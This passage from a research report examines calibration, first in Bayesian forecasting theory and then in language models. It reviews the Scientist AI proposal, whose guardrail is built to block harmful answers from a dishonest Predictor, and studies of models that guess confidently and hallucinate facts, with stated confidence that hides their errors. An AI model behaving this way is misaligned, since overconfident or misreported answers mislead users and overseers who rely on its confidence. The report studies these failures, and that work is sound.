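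Dawid found the result troubling. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature and thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding it, but over many days 80% of the maxima are higher than the temperatures named. The forecaster has already used this record in choosing tomorrow's figure, so it is still sure that the chance is 50%. As Dawid put it, the forecaster must "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated", whatever the evidence. Dawid thought a sensible forecaster should instead treat its own distribution as tentative, test it against results and replace it if it fails, even though this is incoherent under the theory. Kadane was less worried, because writing down Π in full would mean anticipating every future discovery and how far it should change one's mind, which nobody can do.

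### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Dawid also showed that, under some mild technical assumptions, the forecaster will actually be calibrated if the prior covers the true process. A coin example shows what can happen when it doesn't.

The coin lands heads 75% of the time. An agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 90% of the time, and starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.1 = 4. A typical run of 200 tosses has 150 heads and 50 tails, which gives

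(2/3)¹⁵⁰ × 4⁵⁰ = e^(−60.82 + 69.31) = e^8.49 ≈ 4,900

The agent now favours 60% by about 5,000 to 1, so it is 99.98% sure of a false hypothesis. More tosses typically make it more confident, because each adds an average of 0.75 × ln(2/3) + 0.25 × ln 4 = 0.042 to the logarithm of the odds. After 2,000 tosses, the typical odds are about 10³⁷ to 1.

Single runs vary a lot, because swapping one tail for a head divides the odds by six. In about 23% of runs, the 200 tosses include at least 155 heads and the agent favours the 90% hypothesis instead, which is also false. Across all runs, the agent favours one of its two wrong hypotheses by more than 20 to 1 roughly six times in seven.

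Suppose someone asks the agent, after the typical run, whether at least 700 of the next 1,000 tosses will be heads. The agent puts the chance at 0.02%, the probability it still gives to the 90% coin. The true chance is over 99.9%. The agent calculated correctly and reports its belief sincerely, but because it is so confident, anyone who relies on low confidence as a sign of error will get no warning.

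The result of the 200 tosses was very unlikely under either hypothesis. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the chance of 150 heads or more would be about six in a million. If it landed heads 90% of the time, the chance of 150 or fewer would be about one in a billion. Bayes's rule ignores this because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. A test of the kind Dawid recommended would show that something is wrong with both.

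Adding the right hypothesis also fixes the problem, though it may take time. If the agent had given the 75% coin a prior probability of one in a thousand, it would favour 75% over 60% by about 43 to 1 after the same 200 tosses. With a prior of one in a million, it would still favour 60% by about 23 to 1 at that point, but after 300 tosses with the same proportion of heads, it would favour 75% by about 6 to 1.

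Some false assumptions don't spoil calibration. In another of Dawid's examples, the agent assumes that the tosses are independent and that the coin has some unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. After r heads in n tosses, it gives the next toss a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. Suppose that each toss actually has a 90% chance of matching the one before. About half of all tosses land heads in the long run, so the agent's forecasts settle near 50% and are calibrated. But after a head, the agent still forecasts about 50% when the true chance of another head is 90%. It never learns this because its prior gives zero probability to any dependence between tosses. An auditor who looked only at tosses that follow a head would quickly notice the error.

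### Every prior leaves something out

The natural remedy is a prior so wide that no process can make the forecaster miscalibrated. Dawid thought that such a prior was doubtful but not impossible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled it out in a one-page paper. Take any forecaster, and suppose that nature sets the true chance of rain according to the forecast x:

- if x is at most 50%, the true chance is x + 50%
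- if x is above 50%, the true chance is 100% − x

When the forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, the true chance is 80%, and when it predicts 80%, the true chance is 20%. The true chance never equals the forecast, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every probability it keeps using. This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because the forecaster's own prior assigns probability zero to such a failure.

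Unlike the weather, people react to forecasts. A prediction that a road will be clear may lead so many drivers to take it that it becomes congested. An agent whose reports change what people do can't assume that those reports won't affect the outcomes it predicts.

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) objected to the certainty itself in a closely related theorem about convergence to the truth. A Bayesian who watches an endless series of coin tosses is certain that its probability for any hypothesis about the series will tend to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. This applies even to hypotheses that no finite number of tosses can settle, such as that from some point on the coin always lands the same way. Belot showed that if an agent stays suitably open-minded about such a hypothesis, the series on which it fails to converge to the truth are "typical" in the topological sense.

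In that sense, a set of series is negligible if any finite run of tosses can continue in a way that permanently rules out the set, or if it is a countable union of such sets. A set is typical if it contains everything outside a negligible set. The agent therefore gives probability zero to a typical event. Belot concluded that Bayesian theory requires a kind of arrogance.

Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied to Belot in 2018. According to Nielsen and Stewart's *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Cisewski and colleagues took Belot to forbid assigning probability 1 to any topologically negligible set, and argued that this ban has unacceptable consequences. Nielsen and Stewart give the example of a fair coin. The share of heads tends to one half with probability 1, but the sequences of tosses in which this happens form a negligible set, so the ban would forbid anyone to believe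 that a coin is fair. Nielsen and Stewart think Belot needs only the weaker premise that a rational agent may sometimes doubt its own convergence. They show that Bayesian theory can allow this doubt if it gives up *countable additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens.

The fair coin also shows that "typical" in the topological sense implies nothing about how often a real agent will fail. For judging an agent, it is more useful to know that the theorem establishes only that the agent expects to reach the truth, not that it will. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) makes this point, and neither side disputes it.

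### Calibration without any knowledge

Oakes's construction defeats a forecaster whose method is fixed. A simpler version makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast is at least 50 points from the outcome. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

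*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker". The rainmaker may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but has to choose the weather before seeing today's random draw. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it could announce the known chance of rain, rounded to the nearest 10%. Whenever it said 70%, the true chance would be between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, the observed frequency would be within 5 points of that range, so the calibration error would be at most 10 points.

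The forecaster doesn't know the rainmaker's strategy, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it doesn't need to. In a finite game where both players can randomise, a player who has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies also has a single strategy that is good against all of them. So there must be a randomised method that is calibrated against every possible rainmaker. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected error down to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points and a million for an error of one point. Several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that it "cannot be true", and it appeared seven years after the technical report.

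A forecaster who uses this method doesn't need to know any meteorology, and its forecasts don't express any view about tomorrow's weather. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of a good world model. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) concludes that people should use the Brier score to identify expertise instead, because it rewards resolution as well as calibration.

They also show how to calibrate any forecaster's output as the results come in, without losing the information in it. Others can therefore repair a forecaster's miscalibration, even if the process keeps changing. But all these methods require the outcome after each forecast. If nobody tells the shop's coding agent which customers its fix has charged twice, it can't use them to correct itself.

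### The Scientist AI

The *Scientist AI*, a system designed to explain and predict but not pursue goals, is the most developed current proposal for using calibrated uncertainty to make AI safer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as both an alternative to AI agents and a check on them. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both explicitly track uncertainty to reduce the risk of overconfident predictions. The system's training objective has a single best solution, so they expect more computing power to bring it closer to that solution and make it safer.

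Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the formal case in July 2026. They describe requirements that a system would have to meet, rather than one that already exists. The central component is a *Predictor*, which takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability Q(y | x). Its target is the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

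where P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world and Dₙ is a dataset of n observations. The prior is meant to be broad and to favour models with short descriptions.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates this posterior. They describe honesty as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", so the Predictor's answers depend on the prior, the class of models and the data, and never on the effects those answers would have. This requires more than saying what one believes, because it also determines what the Predictor should believe. It doesn't require those beliefs to be true, and they state that the posterior can be mistaken if the models are wrong, the data are too few or the prior is bad.

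The training data mark most text as a claim that somebody made, which is meant to keep the Predictor from picking up falsehoods by imitation. For example, the data might record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. This is true as a record of the claim. The statement that the Earth accelerates upward is treated separately, and the Predictor has to work out its probability from all the evidence.

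#### Confident departures from the posterior

Bengio and colleagues are particularly concerned about confident falsehoods, and they define a failure that comes close to them. For a small number ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if

- Q is above 1 − ρ/2 but Pₙ is below 1 − ρ, or
- Q is below ρ/2 but Pₙ is above ρ

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it assigns more than 95% probability to a statement whose posterior probability is below 90%, or less than 5% to one whose posterior probability is above 10%. The share of such failures among the questions asked in use provably tends to zero as training continues.

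The proof takes only a few lines. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between the Predictor and the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough training, the Predictor comes arbitrarily close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions asked in use, so the share of failures must vanish too. The proof depends almost entirely on this assumption, which already covers whatever questions people go on to ask. Even then, some overconfident answers may remain on rare questions. Bengio and colleagues compare these to well-established scientific theories that fail under conditions nobody had tested.

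The guarantee also compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the truth. Suppose the prior covers only the 60% and 90% coins. After the 200 tosses, the target posterior for the 60% coin is 99.98%. A Predictor that gives exactly this answer is wrong, even though it is perfectly honest by the definition and has no confident departures.

Bengio and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that at least one model in the class be correct. To support this requirement, they let a model be any computer program, so the class should include every known scientific theory, which is much better than including only two coins. But a prior that favours short descriptions gives a complicated truth a low initial probability, and a simpler falsehood can remain more probable for a long time. The one-in-a-million hypothesis remained less probable than a false one until some point between 200 and 300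 tosses. Until there is enough data to correct this, the Predictor's target is itself confidently wrong, and more computing power only brings the Predictor closer to that target.

The design addresses Oakes's problem of forecasts that change what they predict. Before the system announces a probability q, it checks whether the Predictor would still give q, given that q had been announced. No q passes this check under Oakes's rule, but the system can choose a forecast very close to the true chance that results. It can announce a probability just above 50%, which makes the true chance just below 50%.

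#### The guardrail

A *guardrail* determines whether the system releases each answer. People first specify a harmful event H. The Predictor then estimates the probability p of H in two cases, one where the system releases the answer and one where it withholds it, and the guardrail compares the two estimates as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by at least a threshold α, the system returns "no prediction" instead.

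Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of harm at 1% if the answer is withheld and 2% if it is released. The log-odds rise by about 0.70, from −4.60 to −3.89, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 withholds the answer. The same test can block an action that an AI agent proposes. The test assumes that holding back is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues note that situations where this is false need separate analysis. The online shop is one such case, because leaving the old code in place also charges customers twice.

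The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm. If the data contain no evidence that a certain kind of database migration destroys records, the posterior will give about the same risk with the migration as without it, and the guardrail will allow the migration.

A different worry is that training might produce a Predictor that isn't honest and gets harmful answers past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its guarded answers would together raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit. Their main theorem states that

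probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so what needs arguing is that R and C should both be small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that nothing in the training rewards a Predictor for making them.

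The paper illustrates this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper stresses that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single false belief about what upsets vulnerable people could cause thousands of these errors at once. If the posterior holds the same false belief, the theorem won't count the Predictor as dangerous, because it measures danger by the posterior's own estimates.

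#### What the guarantee leaves out

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their safety argument doesn't cover harms from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute". They also say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards, or whether the finite dataset contains enough information to identify them. Someone has to check or assume that the posterior's own guarded answers would stay within the risk limit. The argument also doesn't cover human misuse, deliberately skewed data or agents built on top of the Predictor.

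These exclusions are reasonable for a paper about hidden goals, but they leave out an agent that is honest, has no hidden goals and is still confidently wrong. The Scientist AI is a serious answer to the worry that an AI might misreport its confidence, but it does much less to address the worry that this confidence might be misplaced.

One objection to Bengio and colleagues' proposal is that an AI's answers may not reveal what it knows internally, which is close to the problem that Friedl and colleagues raised about training on behaviour. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor can reason through intermediate statements in plain language, each with its own probability, and that training penalises it if these are inconsistent. They accept that this is only a partial solution, since some internal beliefs may never be put into words, but argue that the safety theorem doesn't depend on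 a full one.

Another objection is that, outside mathematics and science, nearly all the data are claims, so the Predictor may never learn to judge whether a claim is true. The Predictor's designers respond by requiring the training to treat the truth of each claim as one possible explanation of why someone made it. A single fact can explain why many independent people say the same thing, and the designers expect the Predictor to favor this kind of explanation because it is compact. They present this as an assumption that needs testing. It looks weakest for popular misconceptions, where a shared mistake explains the agreement just as compactly. The Predictor then needs other evidence, such as measurements, to distinguish a fact from a shared mistake.

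The most direct objection is that exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable, and that real data are finite, shifting and sometimes adversarial. Bengio and colleagues answer that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. Until then, they recommend wide safety margins and abstaining whenever uncertainty is large. They add that approximation errors don't by themselves give a system a motive to steer the world. This is sound advice for errors that show up as uncertainty, but it wouldn't have helped the agent with the coin, which had left only 0.02% of its probability for an alternative that was also false.

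## How well does a language model's stated confidence match its accuracy on questions?

A language model's stated confidence is usually too high, and it often separates right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal probabilities do. The most encouraging early results were about those probabilities.

### Early evidence that models know what they know

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. They mainly studied *pretrained* models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured confidence by the probability each model assigned to each answer's letter. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, including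 the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

Replacing the last answer option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. With ordinary options, a model only has to compare a few candidates, and it can do this well without knowing whether any of them is true. The Bayesian agent with the coin had the same limitation.

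Kadavath and colleagues then had the models estimate their own reliability in two ways. The first, *P(True)*, is the probability the model assigns to "True" when it judges its own answer. Without solved examples, *P(True)* was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With twenty examples it was reasonably calibrated, and on short answers it improved further if the model saw five of its own attempts before judging one of them. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this difference was greater for larger models.

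The second estimate, *P(IK)* (short for "I know"), is the probability that the model knows the answer, estimated before it proposes one. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict the share that would be right, using an extra numerical output instead of words. On new trivia questions, the estimate was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. It also rose when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model's estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the one in Idaho.

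P(IK) may reflect how hard a question is more than what a particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text. Each model's average P(IK) was only about six percentage points higher on questions that it alone got right than on questions that only the other got right. This difference shows some self-knowledge, but not much for an agent that needs to notice the gaps in its own knowledge that other models may not share.

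Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it can answer a question correctly, was less reliable in new domains. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) still ranked arithmetic problems well (AUROC 0.93), but its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.194, compared with 0.042 when training had included arithmetic. On a story-completion task its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always estimating 50%. The model gave almost every question in that task a low probability, so most of its errors were underconfident, which is safer than overconfidence. The researchers also warned that their analysis didn't distinguish the truth from what humans say, and that models with further training might be less well calibrated.

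### Why pretraining rewards accurate probabilities

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pretraining tends to produce calibration. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x from the training data. Take the set A of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss has size

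δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

where p(A) is how often texts in A really occur. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training hasn't finished. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ. This is calibration at a single threshold, which is weaker than a low expected calibration error (ECE).

A calibrated text predictor can still write falsehoods in a confident tone. If the training data never mention a person's birthday, the best the model can do is give each date a probability of about 1/365. It then writes one of those dates, and the sentence looks just like one about a birthday it knows. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such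 facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty, but the sentence it writes does not. Later training is supposed to make it say "I don't know" when it is uncertain. A model that does this no longer matches the distribution of ordinary text, so it is no longer calibrated in Kalai and colleagues' sense, but the accuracy of the answers it does give can still match its stated confidence.

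### Why rewards for correct answers encourage guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect p points for guessing and zero for abstaining, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score this way. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which gives credit for a software fix only if it passes the tests. On such a benchmark, the shop's coding agent would gain no points by warning that its fix might fail in production. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but these benchmarks score both the same.

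Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should come with a *confidence target* t. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for answering at four targets. Abstaining always scores zero.

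| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A single target shows only whether the model's confidence in its answer is above or below that level. Testing at several targets narrows the range without requiring the model to state a number. But 99% confidence in a false belief exceeds every target in the table, so this scoring discourages guesses but does not identify confident errors.

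Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 factual questions to four models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, the scores imply that the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Someone who wanted fewer false statements would probably accept that trade, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank GPT-5 lower with the safeguard than without it. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero.

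The same experiment showed how overconfident these models were. With a penalty of 3 or 9 for errors and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the instructions stated that answering was worthwhile only above 75%. People rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so good behaviour under explicit scoring may not carry over to ordinary use.

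### Confidence during training on correctness

Many reasoning models are trained with rewards for correct answers, which can make them more overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. They trained it by sampling several solutions to each mathematics problem and reinforcing the ones that a program marked as correct. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy improved, but its overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure works like the ECE but counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

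The reward explains part of this. A model's expected reward on a problem is the total probability it gives to correct solutions. If it gives 60% to a correct solution and 40% to a wrong one, moving the 40% to the correct one raises the expected reward, and the model gains nothing by keeping some doubt. Putting all the probability on one correct response is therefore optimal, but spreading it over several correct responses earns just as much. Ma and colleagues overstate the result when they claim that every optimum puts all the probability on a single response. They argue that a model trained this way will put just as much probability on its favoured answer to similar problems where that answer is wrong.

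Some of this damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined models trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people's ratings provide the reward. These models seemed badly miscalibrated, but flattening all their probabilities by the same fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that no such adjustment could fix. In Qwen3-8B, the variance of the confidences fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, leaving a typical confidence only about three percentage points from the average. Recalibration can spread the confidences out again if right answers still get slightly higher numbers than wrong ones. But a model that states "98%" for nearly every answer gives users very little help in judging which answers to trust.

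### Current scores on question benchmarks

The frontier models of 2026 answer many more factual questions correctly than those of 2025, but the most accurate ones still guess a lot. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the leader scored 13.

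The table gives the most accurate model in each of three later sets of results from Artificial Analysis: *AA-Omniscience* in April 2026, the September results, and the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from late 2026. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and net score.

| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong answers as a share of all misses |
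|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Version 1.1 dropped the questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the progress in the last row is probably understated. Most of the progress came from answering more questions correctly. The share of questions that the model declined or got partly right hardly changed, and when Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't give a right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, are far more cautious and give a wrong answer in only 4% of such cases. This rate also needs careful interpretation, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. The lowest rate in September was 1%, from a very small model,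 MiniCPM5-1B.

A new model isn't always more cautious than the one before it. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

These benchmarks record whether a model answers, but not how sure it says it is. Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions, asks for a stated confidence with each answer. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports calibration error in percentage points, using a measure like the ECE that squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root. When the benchmark launched, models typically had less than 10% accuracy and errors above 80 points. In August 2025, the most accurate model had 25.3% accuracy and an error of 50 points.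 The University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* identifies this model as GPT-5. Accuracy didn't determine calibration, since two other models had similar accuracies of 21.6% and 20.3% but errors of 72 and 34 points, respectively.

Humanity's Last Exam exaggerates overconfidence because its creators accepted a question only if several leading models had answered it wrong or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 10,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 2,000 wrong. A benchmark made of just those 2,000 would show 0% accuracy and a calibration error of 80 points. Later models weren't used to select the questions, but they may share many of the earlier models' misconceptions. Selection can't fully explain the overconfidence, because Ma and colleagues found an expected calibration error above 0.3 for every model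 they tested on ordinary mathematics competitions, whose questions weren't filtered this way.

### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This might improve calibration, because a model that has tried to solve a problem has more evidence about whether it succeeded. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving each problem. Confidence after solving was often better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On logic problems, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, fell from 0.767 to 0.695. The extra reasoning apparently made the model more confident in wrong answers.

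The two confidences are also estimates of different things, as *CALIBER* (2026) points out. Before reasoning, the model estimates whether it can solve the problem, and afterwards it estimates whether this particular answer is right. If it succeeds in six attempts out of ten, it should state 60% confidence beforehand. After an attempt, it might rightly state 95% if it managed to check the answer, or 10% if it got stuck. A large change in confidence is therefore not a fault if it goes in the right direction.

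The evidence on whether reasoning helps models admit ignorance is also mixed. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asked models questions about videos, including some that nobody could answer from the video. In one pair of otherwise similar models, the version that reasons before answering had an abstention rate 4 to 13 percentage points higher on the unanswerable questions. In another pair, the reasoning version abstained less. The paper concludes that the benefit depends on how the developer trained the model to reason.

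A model that expresses doubt while reasoning isn't necessarily less likely to be right. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 chains of reasoning from 15 models. Training models to reason made them express uncertainty more often, but these expressions were often unrelated to whether the answer was right, and sometimes negatively related. Well-calibrated confidence within the reasoning was among the best signs of a correct answer. Searching an agent's reasoning for phrases like "I'm not sure" would therefore be a poor way to choose which answers to check.

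### Stated confidence and internal confidence

The case for optimism rests on probabilities that researchers read from a model, but users mostly see what the model says, which can be very different. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, under 19 conditions such as dim light and heavy compression. Its average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, including 0.87 in the worst low-light condition, where it was right only 22% of the time. Internal confidence from the same predictions detected errors well, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.99, although each condition had only about 100 examples.

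This is an extreme case, but small language models without vision behave similarly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. The paper calls this a "readout failure", in which the model has a useful signal but doesn't put it into words. It cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the direction in a model's activations that tracks calibration is at right angles to the one that tracks stated confidence. Activations can shift along one direction without shifting along the other, so the model can become less likely to be right without stating lower confidence.

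Changing the prompt doesn't reliably make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy better. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that telling a model to base its stated confidence on its internal probabilities doesn't by itself make it do so, and that the tone of a prompt can raise stated confidence without making it more informative. Stated confidence can also rise and fall with internal confidence but remain too high. In that case, it may still help to rank answers, but it isn't reliable as a probability.

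A model's stated confidence may match its accuracy slightly better when expressed in words than in numbers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that hedges such as "probably" were better calibrated than stated percentages, though internal token probabilities were best on multiple-choice questions. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages tested. But the confidence readers inferred from a hedge didn't match the model's confidence in that answer, so even an honest model's hedges could mislead readers about how sure it was.

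Stated confidence is sometimes a better guide to accuracy than a model's internal probabilities, especially for reasoning models. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven tests on reasoning models. One likely reason is that much of the uncertainty is in the reasoning. If a model hesitates between B and C for a page and then concludes "B", the final token may have a probability near 100% despite that hesitation. The paper also found that stated confidence is a better indicator of whether the model will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right.

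Evans and colleagues suggested looking at what the model does when the two measures disagree. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides a test by giving four models the chance to abstain. Stated confidence and token-based confidence were only weakly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4). Each helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the other, so neither alone captures what the model acts on.

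Calibrated uncertainty can help honest agents flag their unreliable beliefs only if they report the confidence they really have. Qwen2-VL-2B doesn't do that, but calling it a liar would be odd, since nothing suggests that its stated confidence of 87% is meant to mislead anyone. It resembles a person who says "pretty sure" out of habit. A test for lies could pass such a model even though its stated confidence doesn't show which answers are unreliable.

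The gap is also partly good news, because Gollakota and colleagues' result implies that better training or a probe might recover an internal signal that predicts errors better than the stated confidence does. Where the internal signal is also wrong, reporting it more faithfully would only pass on the same error.

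## Does calibration survive a change of conditions?

Calibration usually gets worse when conditions change, and a correction fitted before the change can make it even worse. Here X is a task, Y = 1 if the agent's answer is right, and f(X) is the agent's confidence in that answer. A distribution shift can take four main forms.

| What changes | In symbols | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
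| The mix of inputs | P(X) | It gets more database migrations and fewer web pages |
| The base rate | P(Y) | The projects are harder, so fewer of its fixes work |
| The relation between input and answer | P(Y given X) | A payment provider changes its rules, so code that used to work now fails |
| The model | f | The operator switches to a compressed version to save memory |

A change in the mix of inputs can alone break calibration. The assistant that gave 80% confidence to every answer was perfectly calibrated because half its questions were about capitals (99% right) and half about citations (61% right). If nine in ten questions are about citations, only 65% of its answers are right, but it still reports 80%. The assistant that reported 99% and 61% stays calibrated because its success rate on each topic hasn't changed. Calibration within groups therefore survives changes in how common those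 groups are.

### A change in the base rate

Suppose a coding agent reports either 90% or 40% confidence in each fix. On the projects used for testing, 80% of its fixes work, and it is perfectly calibrated. It then moves to harder projects, where only 40% of its fixes work. It distinguishes working fixes from failing ones as well as before, still giving 90% confidence to nine in ten of the fixes that work and four in ten of those that fail.

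| Projects | Confidence | Work | Fail | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 90% | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| Test | 40% | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Harder | 90% | 360 | 240 | 60% |
| Harder | 40% | 40 | 360 | 10% |

The AUROC is 0.75 on both sets of projects, so discrimination is unchanged, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.30. If a developer checks only the fixes rated 40%, the share of unchecked fixes that fail goes from 10% to 40%.

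Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct for this:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

For the 90% reports, this gives odds of 9 × (2/3 ÷ 4) = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) points to research on such corrections. Some of these corrections don't require outcomes from the new projects. If b is the new base rate, the share of fixes rated 90% should be 0.9b + 0.4(1 − b). That share is now 60%, so b = 40%, which is the correct rate.

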